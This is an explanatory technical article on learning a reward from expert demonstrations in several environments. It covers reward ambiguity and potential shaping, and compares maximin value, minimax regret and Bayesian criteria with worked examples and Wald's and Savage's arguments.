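# Learning a reward from demonstrations in several environments: maximin, minimax regret and the posterior mean

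## Why does watching an expert in one environment leave the reward undetermined?

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing an agent might do, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recordings of an expert, such as a driver, and searches for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour makes sense. People usually want the reward rather than a copy of the behaviour because they intend to use it somewhere else. Behaviour that is optimal for the expert may not be optimal for an agent with different dynamics or capabilities (see the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026), but an agent that has the expert's reward can work out what to do in the new setting.

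Behaviour almost never determines the reward. Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover a controller's cost function from its optimal policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first characterisation of all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and identified degeneracy, the existence of many such rewards, as a key issue. Many of these rewards lead to the same behaviour in the expert's environment but different behaviour elsewhere. An agent that has watched an expert in one environment, or in several, therefore still has to choose among these rewards, and its choice needs to perform acceptably across a range of environments.

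### The decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state $s$, picks an action $a$, receives a reward $R(s,a)$, and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$. "Environment" here means the transition function $T$, so two mazes with the same squares but different walls are two environments. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, and a distribution $\omega$ gives the probability of starting in each state.

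A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the discounted reward it collects on average,

$$V^{\pi}_{R,T}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;\pi,T,\,s_0\sim\omega\Big],$$

and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. $Q^{*}_{R,T}(s,a)$ stands for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The regret of a policy, or its suboptimality, is the value it gives up:

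$$\ell_R(T,\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}_{R,T}-V^{\pi}_{R,T}.$$

Both terms use the same reward and the same environment. The regret that ultimately matters is regret under the expert's true reward, which the agent cannot compute because it does not know that reward.

Some papers define the reward as a function of the state alone, others as a function of the state and action, and others as a function $R(s,a,s')$ that also depends on the next state. The choice is mostly notational in a single environment, but it matters a good deal across several.

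### What the expert is supposed to be doing

Nobody can infer a reward from behaviour without assuming some link between the two. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, work with the three common assumptions, or behaviour models. Ng and Russell's is that the expert is optimal:

$$\pi_E\in\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{R,T}.$$

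The entropy-regularised model supposes that the expert likes reward but also likes to keep its actions varied. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\big(R(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the action probabilities and $\lambda$ sets how much variety is worth. The resulting policy is $\pi_E(a\mid s)=\exp\big((Q_\lambda(s,a)-V_\lambda(s))/\lambda\big)$, where $Q_\lambda$ and $V_\lambda$ are the optimal values with the entropy bonus included.

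Then there is the Boltzmann model, which Ramachandran and Amir (2007) used when they introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a method that returns a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. Here the expert picks actions by a softmax over the ordinary optimal values:

$$\pi_E(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(c\,Q^{*}_{R,T}(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(c\,Q^{*}_{R,T}(s,a')\big)}.$$

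A larger $c$ means a more reliable expert. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, an expert with $c=1$ chooses it with odds of about 2.7 to 1, and an expert with $c=5$ with odds of about 148 to 1. The two noisy models look alike, but the Boltzmann expert values each action as if it would act perfectly afterwards, while the entropy-regularised expert takes its own later randomness into account.

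None of the three behaviour models describes people accurately. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes, for example, that people discount the future hyperbolically rather than exponentially and are often sensitive to risk. This is a serious problem, but it is separate from the ambiguity described below, which remains even when the behaviour model is exactly right and the demonstrations are unlimited.

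The feasible set is the set of all rewards that are consistent with the demonstrations under the chosen model. For an optimal expert whose policy is visible in every state, and rewards that depend only on the state, Ng and Russell's result gives it explicitly. Write $P_a$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $P_\pi$ for the one under the expert's policy. Then $R$ is feasible exactly when

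$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the value of the expert's policy from each state. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, the expected value of the next state be at least as high under the expert's action as under any alternative. These conditions are linear in $R$, so multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number, or adding two feasible rewards, gives another feasible reward. The feasible set is therefore a convex cone with its tip at the zero reward.

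### Rewards that no demonstration can separate

The zero reward, at the tip of the cone, is a valid but useless solution to the inverse problem. If the reward is zero everywhere, or any other constant, every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that further experiments cannot rule out this explanation. The two noisy models do rule it out, because under them an expert with a constant reward would choose its actions uniformly at random, and a real expert generally does not.

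Shifting and rescaling the reward are less of a problem. Adding the same constant to every reward is like giving the agent a fixed income that its actions can't affect, as long as the process never ends. Multiplying by a positive constant is like counting in cents instead of dollars. Amin and Singh prove for state rewards that neither change alters the optimal policies in any environment, so an agent that learns the reward only up to shift and scale loses nothing it needs for planning. If the expert is noisy and $c$ or $\lambda$ is known, the agent can learn the scale too, because how often the expert takes each action depends on the size of the differences in value.

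The ambiguity matters much more in states the expert never enters. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) illustrates this with a maze that contains three goal squares and some squares of lava. The expert walks to the closest goal and avoids the lava. Even a thousand demonstrations in that maze would all show a walk to the same goal. The other two goals would never appear in the data, and neither would any lava away from the route.

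Suppose the nearest goal in such a maze is five steps away and pays 1, a second goal is twelve steps away, reaching a goal ends the episode, and $\gamma=0.9$. If an optimal expert walks to the nearest goal, the second goal pays at most $0.9^{-7}$, or about 2.1, since otherwise the longer walk would have been worth it. The demonstrations set no lower limit, so the second goal could even carry a large penalty. A Boltzmann expert would occasionally go to the second goal, but the more competent the expert, the more demonstrations it would take to see this.

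*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that the reward can take effectively any value where an optimal expert does not go, as long as it doesn't make leaving the expert's path attractive. A noisy expert takes every action with some probability, so with unlimited data its demonstrations miss only the states that can't be reached from the start.

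Even seeing the expert's choice in every square can leave the reward ambiguous. In the maze, it would expose the other two goals, because an expert standing next to one would step onto it. But Amin and Singh give a grid world where the expert takes a shortest path to a square $x$ from every square, and two explanations fit all of its choices. Perhaps only $x$ carries reward, or perhaps a square $y$ carries a smaller reward too, and the expert passes through $y$ whenever a shortest path to $x$ allows it. Moving the walls separates the two explanations. The expert's behavior in one new layout shows that $y$ is rewarding, and its behavior in another shows that it prefers $y$ when $x$ is at least eleven steps away and $y$ is at most four.

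An optimal expert reveals which action is best in each state, but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues show how wide a range of rewards this allows. We can choose any function on the states as the value function. We then set the rewards of the expert's actions to produce those values, and set the reward of every other action low enough to make it worse than the expert's, by any amount. This procedure produces all the feasible rewards and no others.

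### Potential shaping

The remaining source of ambiguity is the most important one for transfer, because it persists when the expert is noisy, its policy is visible in every state, and $c$ or $\lambda$ is known. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give the short proof that it is harmless. Add up the extra terms along a trajectory $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$ with their discounts:

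$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big)+\cdots$$

The intermediate potentials cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After $n$ steps, only $\gamma^{n}\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, and if the potential is bounded, the first term goes to zero as $n$ grows. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends on the starting state, which the agent does not choose. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) explains that one can inflate the reward now and take it back at the next step without changing the optimal policy in the long run.

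Nothing in this proof mentions the transition function. A shaped reward that looks at the next state has the same optimal policies as the original in every environment, so it might seem that shaping could never hurt transfer. The catch comes with rewards on state-action pairs, which much of the literature uses. Such a reward cannot wait to see where the agent lands. It has to include the average over next states in advance:

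$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The reward now contains $T$. The change is harmless in the environment whose transition function was used to compute the average, but it need not be harmless in another.

For example, an agent at a junction can turn left into the west room or right into the east room, and it then stays in that room forever. The true reward is 1 for turning left and 0 for everything else, including being in a room. With $\gamma=0.9$, we shape this reward using a potential of 10 in the east room and 0 elsewhere. The shaped reward for turning right is $0.9\times10=9$, and each later step in the east room gives $0.9\times10-10=-1$. Discounted to the junction, those later rewards sum to $-9$, so turning right is worth 0 in total. Turning left is still worth 1, so an agent trained on the shaped reward turns left, as the expert does.

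If the corridors are swapped, so that left leads east and right leads west, the shaped reward still gives 9 for turning right, but the east room's penalties, which the 9 had offset, no longer follow. Turning right is now worth 9, and turning left, which leads to the east room, is worth $1-9=-8$. An agent that plans with this reward turns right and misses the only real reward.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that for an entropy-regularised expert and state-action rewards this is the whole of the ambiguity. Rearranging the formula for the expert's policy gives

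$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

and they prove that *any* function $v$ of the state may stand in for the unknown value function. Each choice yields exactly one reward that reproduces the policy. The terms in $v$ are potential shaping with $\Phi=-v$. A count of unknowns agrees: with 100 states and 4 actions there are 400 rewards to find, while the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to one. The 100 missing numbers are the values of $v$. Cao and colleagues trace the gap to the fact that an action's value mixes immediate reward with the worth of the states it leads to, and behaviour in one environment shows only the mixture.

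Letting the reward depend on the next state makes shaping harmless in every environment, but it introduces a worse ambiguity. In a single environment, only the average reward over next states affects behaviour. If an action leads to grass or ice with equal probability, rewards of 0 for both have the same average as 10 for grass and −10 for ice, so no expert in that environment could reveal which pair is right. In an environment where the action leads to grass nine times in ten, the first pair still averages 0 but the second averages 8. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever two transition functions differ, for any chosen average there is a reward that is indistinguishable from the true one in the first environment and has that average in the second. Defining rewards on state-action pairs rules this out, but only by assuming that the next state doesn't affect the reward. If the expert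 does care where it lands, its average reward for an action changes with the environment, so there is no single state-action reward to recover.

### One reward, several environments

This ambiguity matters little if the agent will act only in the expert's environment, because planning with a feasible reward there reproduces the expert's behavior, except in degenerate cases such as a constant reward. It matters when the reward is reused in a different environment. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a robot whose demonstrations come from a simulator but which must work in the real world. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could train the policy of another car in another city. Rolland and colleagues point out that predicting the effect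 of a tax on financial transactions requires knowing what investors want, since the tax changes the environment in which they trade.

The general problem, close to the form in which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state it, is as follows. There are $K$ demonstration environments $T_1,\dots,T_K$ with the same states and actions, and a set of demonstrations from each. One true reward $R^{*}$, unknown to the learner, lies behind all of them. There is also a set $\mathcal{T}$ of target environments, which may or may not include the demonstration environments. The learner outputs a reward estimate $\hat R$. In each target environment $T$ the agent replans: it computes a fresh policy $\hat\pi_T$ that is optimal for $\hat R$ there, with $T$ by then known or available as a simulator. The estimate is transferable, to within $\varepsilon$, if

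$$\ell_{R^{*}}(T,\hat\pi_T)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }T\in\mathcal{T}.$$

The condition requires only that the policies $\hat R$ produces lose little when measured by the expert's reward $R^{*}$. $\hat R$ does not have to equal $R^{*}$ or even resemble it.

Ratliff and colleagues learned from several environments at once in 2006, early in the field's history, though Cao and colleagues note that they did not try to estimate the true reward. In 2016, Amin and Singh made the choice of environments part of the problem. Cao and colleagues then showed that, for entropy-regularised experts, two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant. More recently, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies how the feasible set shrinks when the demonstrations come from several suboptimal demonstrators.

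Extra environments help because the true reward must lie in the intersection of all their feasible sets. In the junction example, if the expert also demonstrated with the corridors swapped, it would turn left again. Under the shaped reward with the advance of 9 it would turn right, so the second demonstration rules out that reward, which no number of demonstrations with the original corridors could do.

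Two environments may still be too few to determine the reward. For an entropy-regularised expert at the junction, any change to the reward that leaves its behaviour the same in both layouts must affect the two rooms equally. Apart from a constant added everywhere, the only such change is a bonus for being at the junction. The expert's behaviour doesn't reveal this bonus because the agent always passes through the junction once and never returns. Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition that detects this kind of remaining ambiguity. The bonus matters only if a target environment lets the agent stay at the junction or return to it, in which case a wrong guess about its size could keep the agent there forever.

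## What does it mean for a reward estimate to be good enough in every environment?

A transferable reward has to keep regret low in every target environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this as minimizing regret in the worst environment when the agent replans with the estimated reward in each one. A learner cannot compute this regret directly because it depends on the true reward $R^{*}$.

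Most algorithms return some feasible reward and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that there is no reason to prefer one feasible reward over another, and that the user gets no estimate of how much a wrong choice could hurt performance. To choose on better grounds, the learner needs a criterion it can evaluate without knowing $R^{*}$. It can plan for the worst candidate reward or average over the candidates, and it can measure success by value or by regret. The resulting criteria can disagree even when the agent has only two options.

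### What the agent knows when it chooses

Write $\mathcal{R}$ for the candidate rewards that remain after the demonstrations, and $P$ for a probability distribution over them, if the learner has one. When the agent replans in a target environment $T$, its policy can depend on $T$ but not on $R^{*}$, and this settles the order of the minima and maxima:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximin value:}\quad & \min_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\;\max_{\pi}\;\min_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\;V^{\pi}_{R,T}\\
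\text{minimax regret:}\quad & \max_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\;\min_{\pi}\;\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\;\ell_R(T,\pi)\\
\text{maximin Bayesian regret:}\quad & \max_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim P}\big[\ell_R(T,\pi)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

From left to right, the order is environment, policy, reward. If the reward came before the policy, the regret problem would be trivial, because an agent that knows the reward can plan for it and have no regret.

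All three objectives are in use. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) maximises the lowest value over all rewards consistent with the experts, who may have worked in different environments from the agent's. Lazzati and Metelli minimise the largest regret when planning under new dynamics. Kleine Buening and colleagues use maximin Bayesian regret to find the environment in which a learner acting on its current beliefs would have the highest expected regret.

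Regret makes more sense than value for comparing environments. In a maze where walls block off every goal and there is nothing to lose, every policy has value zero, so under maximin value this maze can set the overall score to zero however well the agent does elsewhere. Regret in the maze is also zero, as it should be, because no choice of reward could have helped. Kleine Buening and colleagues similarly use regret because it stays close to zero in degenerate environments, where no policy could do well.

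An agent that repeats the whole worst-case calculation in each environment can treat the environments separately. A learner that has to hand over one reward estimate can't. Writing $\pi_{\hat R,T}$ for the policy that is optimal for $\hat R$ in $T$, its problem is

$$\min_{\hat R}\;\max_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\;\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\;\ell_R(T,\pi_{\hat R,T}).$$

An estimate ranks outcomes the same way in every environment, so the guarantee here can be weaker than the one from separate calculations for each environment, but never stronger. Lazzati and Metelli also point out that the reward with the smallest worst-case loss may lie outside the feasible set, although work in the field has concentrated on finding a reward inside it.

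None of this asks a single fixed policy to survive unknown dynamics. That would be a harder problem, with the policy chosen before the environment:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\;\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\;\ell_R(T,\pi).$$

Suppose an agent knows the reward perfectly. One door leads to a prize of 7 and another to a prize of 3, but somebody may have swapped the doors. An agent that can see the layout takes the 7 and has no regret. An agent that must commit to left or right in advance minimizes its worst-case expected regret by tossing a coin, which gives an expected regret of 2 in both layouts. Work on robust Markov decision processes addresses this kind of uncertainty about transitions, and Huang and colleagues remark that it produces very pessimistic policies. An agent that replans in each environment avoids that pessimism because it is uncertain only about the reward.

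### Two candidate rewards and four outcomes

As an illustration, suppose that every environment lasts one step and offers a menu of outcomes. The agent picks an outcome, collects its reward and stops. There are four possible outcomes and two candidate rewards:

| | $u$ | $v$ | $w$ | $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward under $R_1$ | 7 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward under $R_2$ | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The expert picks $v$ from the menu $\{v,x\}$. Both candidates assign a reward of 3 to $v$ and 2 to $x$, so this choice rules out neither. A noisy expert would not help either, because the gap between $v$ and $x$ is 1 under both candidates, so both predict the same choice probabilities. More demonstrations from this menu, however many, would leave the odds between $R_1$ and $R_2$ unchanged.

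Now the agent faces the menu $\{u,v\}$:

| Choice | Value under $R_1$ | Value under $R_2$ | Lowest value | Regret under $R_1$ | Regret under $R_2$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| $v$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Maximin value picks $v$ because it yields 3 whichever reward is true, while $u$ might yield nothing. Minimax regret picks $u$ because choosing $v$ gives up 4 if $R_1$ is true, whereas choosing $u$ gives up at most 3.

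Suppose a Bayesian assigns probability $p$ to $R_1$. Choosing $u$ has expected regret $3(1-p)$ and choosing $v$ has expected regret $4p$, so the Bayesian picks $u$ if $p$ is above $3/7$. The demonstrations did not change $p$, so the prior alone determines the choice. With even odds, the smallest expected regret is 1.5 in $\{u,v\}$, 1 in $\{v,w\}$ and 2.5 in $\{u,w\}$, so $\{u,w\}$ is the worst of these three menus under maximin Bayesian regret.

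Randomising can reduce the largest expected regret. If the agent plays $u$ with probability $q$, its expected regret is $4(1-q)$ under $R_1$ and $3q$ under $R_2$. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $q=4/7$, where both are $12/7$, or about 1.7, compared with 3 without randomising. This guarantee holds only on average, and on any single occasion the agent's regret is still 0, 3 or 4. Randomising doesn't improve the maximin value here, because any chance of playing $u$ lowers the expected value under $R_2$ below 3. A Bayesian never gains from randomising, because an average of several expected values can't exceed the highest of them.

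An agent that plans with a single reward estimate will not usually randomise. It takes whichever of $u$ and $v$ the estimate ranks higher, and could mix them only if they tied exactly. Without a tie, the best guarantee it can achieve in this menu is a largest regret of 3. An agent can achieve $12/7$ only if it plans against both candidates at once or has some other reason to mix its actions.

The criteria sometimes agree. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an expert takes the top of two routes, which is worth 100 under one candidate reward and 70 under another. The bottom route is worth 90 under both. The expert may fall short of the optimum by up to 25, so its choice is consistent with both candidates. The bottom route is best under maximin value because it guarantees 90. It is also best under minimax regret if randomising between routes isn't allowed, because its regret is at most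 10, while the top route's can reach 20.

### Constants that behaviour cannot reveal

Suppose we add 10 to every outcome under $R_2$. In the menu $\{u,v\}$, $u$ is now worth 7 or 10 and $v$ is worth 3 or 13. The lowest value is now 7 for $u$ and still 3 for $v$, so maximin value switches to $u$. The regrets don't change, because the best option gains the same 10 as every other option. Adding any constant above 3 would have the same effect.

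We can't learn from any demonstration whether to add the 10, because the expert would act the same way with or without it in every menu. In sequential problems that never end, adding a constant to the reward changes every policy's value by the same amount, and so does potential shaping that depends on the next state. Neither change affects regret or the choice of a Bayesian who minimises expected regret.

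Maximin value therefore needs a convention about where zero lies under each candidate. Natural-looking conventions give opposite answers here, because maximin value picks whichever option has its reward set to zero. If we set the reward of $v$ to zero under both candidates, then $u$ is worth 4 under $R_1$ and −3 under $R_2$, so maximin value picks $v$. If we set the reward of $u$ to zero instead, $v$ is worth −4 under $R_1$ and 3 under $R_2$, so it picks $u$.

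Sometimes a particular reference point makes sense. For example, a worker who wants a new job that is sure not to leave them worse off might measure from their current salary. Apprenticeship learning looks for a policy that does at least as well as the expert's under every candidate reward, so it in effect sets the zero at the expert's performance. In the two-route example, this favours the top route, because switching to the bottom one might lose 10 relative to the expert. But this reference point isn't available in an environment where the expert has never acted.

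Making the rule less pessimistic does not solve the problem. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) describe Hurwicz's compromise, which scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst values. The weight on the best value is called the "coefficient of optimism". At a coefficient of 0.2, $u$ originally scores 1.4 and $v$ scores 3. After 10 is added under $R_2$, $u$ scores 7.6 and $v$ scores 5, so the choice changes from $v$ to $u$ under this rule too.

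Regret is the shortfall from the best attainable value, measured separately for each candidate and each environment, so it needs no convention. If we add 4 under $R_2$ rather than 10, the best outcome in $\{u,v\}$ is worth 7 under both candidates. Value is then 7 minus regret, so maximising the lowest value is the same problem as minimising the largest regret, and both rules play $u$ with probability $4/7$. In the menu $\{u,w\}$ the constant that has this effect is 2, so no single constant turns maximin value into minimax regret in every environment. Because regret's reference point depends on the menu, adding an outcome can change which of the old outcomes is preferred under minimax regret.

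Regret is still sensitive to scale. Multiplying $R_1$ by 10 raises the regret of choosing $v$ from 4 to 40, but an optimal expert behaves the same way under both rewards. If the candidates include every positive multiple of a reward, the largest regret is infinite unless the agent's policy is optimal for that reward. Any worst-case rule therefore needs either a noisy expert whose behaviour shows the scale or a limit on the size of rewards. Huang and colleagues limit the weights of their reward to between −1 and 1, and Lazzati and Metelli limit rewards to between 0 and 1. Such limits also give maximin value a zero point, but the expert's behaviour provides no evidence for it.

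### Wald's rule and Savage's version of it

Both worst-case criteria come from mid-century statistics. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Abraham Wald (1950) recommends the minimax solution, which makes the largest expected loss as small as possible. He considers it reasonable when no prior distribution over the states of the world exists, or when the experimenter does not know it. Wald treats the problem as a game in which Nature picks the true state. He concedes that Nature does not want to harm the experimenter, but because its choice is unknown, he considers it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did.

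Wald also showed that, under general conditions, a minimax solution is what a Bayesian would choose under a particular prior. Wald calls this prior least favourable because it is the one under which the best decision has the highest expected loss. With regret as the loss, the least favourable prior in $\{u,v\}$ gives $R_1$ a probability of $3/7$. Under that prior, $u$ and $v$ both have an expected regret of $12/7$, which is what randomising guarantees. In $\{u,w\}$, however, the least favourable probability of $R_1$ is $5/12$. An agent that minimises its largest regret therefore acts as though its beliefs about the expert changed with the environment, which is odd if the expert's reward is the same everywhere.

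Wald defined loss as negative income, so his original rule is maximin value. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published 1954), Savage replaces negative income with the difference between the income a person gets and the most they could have got by knowing the true state. Savage calls this difference "loss" and avoids "regret", partly because that word suggests that people eventually learn what they missed, which an agent with a learned reward may never do. The two versions coincide when the best attainable income is zero in every state, which is the same kind of alignment as adding 4 under $R_2$. Savage reports that Wald regarded such problems as typical.

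Savage's main argument against the negative-income version is that it can lead a person to ignore evidence. Someone about to use a ladder doesn't know whether it is defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 in either case. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. The surest way to avoid losing more than 1 is to throw the ladder away, and Savage shows that this remains true even with a free test. Suppose the test is right 99 times in 100 and the person uses the ladder only when it passes. If the ladder is defective, the person's expected income is −1.09, slightly worse than the −1 from always throwing it away. A person who follows maximin value therefore ignores the test, and would ignore any test that sometimes passes a defective ladder.

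Under minimax regret, the same person follows the test. Always throwing the ladder away has a regret of 2 if the ladder is sound, while following the test has an expected regret of 0.09 if the ladder is defective and 0.02 if it is sound. Savage calls the negative-income rule "utterly untenable for statistics", and the example supports his judgment.

Demonstrations from a noisy expert are evidence of this kind, because they make some candidate rewards unlikely without excluding them. A learner that plans in advance how it will respond to demonstrations can use them under minimax regret, just as the owner of the ladder uses the test. Under either maximin or minimax regret, a learner that waits until it has seen the demonstrations and then gives full weight to every candidate still possible loses the information about how likely each one is.

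### Are worst-case rules too cautious?

Minimax regret can still seem too cautious. Savage imagines an even-money bet, offered in the early 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, a person would choose a side by tossing a fair coin. Almost anyone would rather have bet against obsolescence, and Savage concludes that the rule cannot be defended categorically. The same problem arises with the menu $\{u,v\}$. An agent that minimises its largest regret will choose $v$ with probability $3/7$, even if everything we know about experts makes $R_1$ nearly certain.

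The rule can also accept much larger losses in other cases to improve the worst case very slightly. In an example that Savage credits to Herman Rubin, a person estimates how often a coin lands heads, and the loss is the square of the error. The obvious estimate is the proportion of heads seen, and the minimax estimate shifts that proportion a little towards one half. With 100,000 tosses, this shift reduces the expected loss by less than 1% if the coin is almost exactly fair, and increases it once the true probability is more than about 0.04 from one half. If the coin always lands heads, the minimax estimate is wrong even though the proportion is exactly right. Only someone who was already fairly sure that the coin was close to fair would prefer the minimax estimate. Savage accepts this as a valid objection and concludes that minimax regret is at best a rule of thumb.

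Savage also says that the rule of thumb is defensible only when the largest regret it allows is small compared with what could go wrong under the alternatives. If a friend with inside knowledge recommends a different choice, a person who follows the rule can answer that its largest possible loss is known and bearable, and that the friend's choice has no such guarantee. Even a person whose own probabilities favour the friend's choice might reply that these probabilities are too vague to risk much on. This defence is weak in $\{u,v\}$, because a guaranteed regret of $12/7$ is large next to the possible losses of 3 and 4.

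For learned rewards, Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the task. If this loss is too high, a better choice among the candidates will not lower it, and the learner has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. Calculating it is useful even to someone who intends to act on a prior, because it shows how much depends on that prior being right.

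The best argument for a worst-case rule is that sometimes nobody can defend a prior. Even giving all the candidates equal probability isn't neutral, because the result depends on how we count them. With $R_1$ and $R_2$ at even odds, a Bayesian picks $u$. Now suppose $R_2$ comes in two versions that differ only in the reward for a state that no menu contains. Equal odds over the three candidates give $R_1$ a probability of $1/3$, which is below $3/7$, so the Bayesian picks $v$ even though nothing relevant to the choice has changed. Real feasible sets usually contain infinitely many rewards, and what "equally likely" means then depends on how we parametrise them.

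In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) studied criteria like these through axioms, conditions that a sensible rule might have to satisfy. Three such conditions show why no criterion is a clear winner. Adding a constant to every option's value under one candidate should not change the choice, but it can under maximin value. Listing a candidate twice should not change the choice either, but it can under equal probabilities. The ranking of two options should not depend on whether a third is available, but it can under minimax regret. A Bayesian whose prior does not depend on how we list the candidates satisfies all three conditions, but has to say where the prior came from.

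For a reward that has to work in several environments, the first condition, that the rule not depend on constants added to the reward, seems the hardest to give up. These constants can't be inferred from demonstrations and don't affect which plan is best, so a rule that depends on them depends on an arbitrary choice of notation. That leaves average or worst-case regret as the criterion, unless the reward has a meaningful zero point, such as a known level of harm.

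Savage's own view moved towards averaging. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces the change from a 1951 review in which Savage defended the minimax rule, though only for groups, to a 1961 paper in which he called the minimax theory of statistics an "acknowledged failure". By the 1972 edition of the book, he listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics, partly for a mathematical reason. He had come to think that the search for decisions that no other decision beats in every state leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities. This is a strong argument against pretending to have no beliefs, but it is less help to a team whose members hold different but reasonable beliefs.

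Savage's defence of the rule for groups applies to such a team, whose members agree on what they value but not on the probabilities. Each member uses their own probabilities to work out how much a proposed action would lose compared with the action they think best. The group then picks the action for which "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion shall be as small as possible", as the 1951 review put it. Savage admits that this is "flagrantly undemocratic", since an opinion counts the same whether one person holds it or a hundred do.

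Suppose two engineers have to decide what the agent should do in $\{u,v\}$. One gives $R_1$ a probability of 0.2 and the other gives it 0.6. The first expects choosing $u$ to lose 1.6 relative to $v$, while the second expects choosing $v$ to lose 1.2 relative to $u$. If they must pick one outcome, they choose $v$ under Savage's group rule. If they can randomise, they choose $u$ with probability $3/7$, and each expects to lose about 0.7. The worst-case expected loss was $12/7$ when any probability was allowed, so even rough agreement about which priors are reasonable removes more than half of it.

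## How is one reward fitted to demonstrations from several environments?

All the criteria compared so far start from a set of candidate rewards or a probability distribution over them, and the learner has to get these from the demonstrations. Having several environments complicates this less than one might expect. If the same reward drives the expert everywhere, then once we fix that reward and the dynamics, the demonstrations $D_1,\dots,D_K$ are independent of one another, and their probabilities multiply:

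$$P(D_1,\dots,D_K\mid R)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(D_k\mid R,T_k).$$

Each factor contains the probabilities of the expert's actions and the probabilities of the next states. The next-state probabilities don't depend on $R$, so they cancel when we compare two rewards. The remaining terms are the probabilities of the expert's actions under each reward, computed using the dynamics of the environment where the expert took them. The product would be wrong for an expert who was still learning the task between demonstrations.

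A left turn at the junction with the corridors swapped rules out the shaped reward if the expert is optimal, and is strong evidence against it even if the expert is noisy. For example, suppose a Boltzmann expert with $c=1$ turns left once in each layout. In the original layout, turning left is worth 1 more than turning right under both the true reward and the shaped reward, so the left turn has a probability of 0.73 under both. With the corridors swapped, its probability is still 0.73 under the true reward, but under the shaped reward turning left is worth 17 less than turning right, so its probability is about 1 in 24 million. The left turn in the swapped layout therefore favours the true reward by about 18 million to 1.

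If the expert is optimal, the learner instead looks for a reward in the intersection of the feasible sets. Maximum margin planning, which Ratliff and colleagues trained on several maps in 2006, is an early method of this kind. It models the reward as a weighted sum of state features and looks for weights that give the expert's route a higher reward than the alternatives by a margin.

Nakata's doctoral thesis, *複数のマルコフ決定過程における逆強化学習に関する研究* (中田, 2021), combines Ng and Russell's inequalities for every environment in one linear program. The program maximises the total gap in value between the expert's action and the next best one, minus a penalty on large rewards. It always has a solution because constant rewards satisfy every inequality, but if the expert makes mistakes, the solution may be useless.

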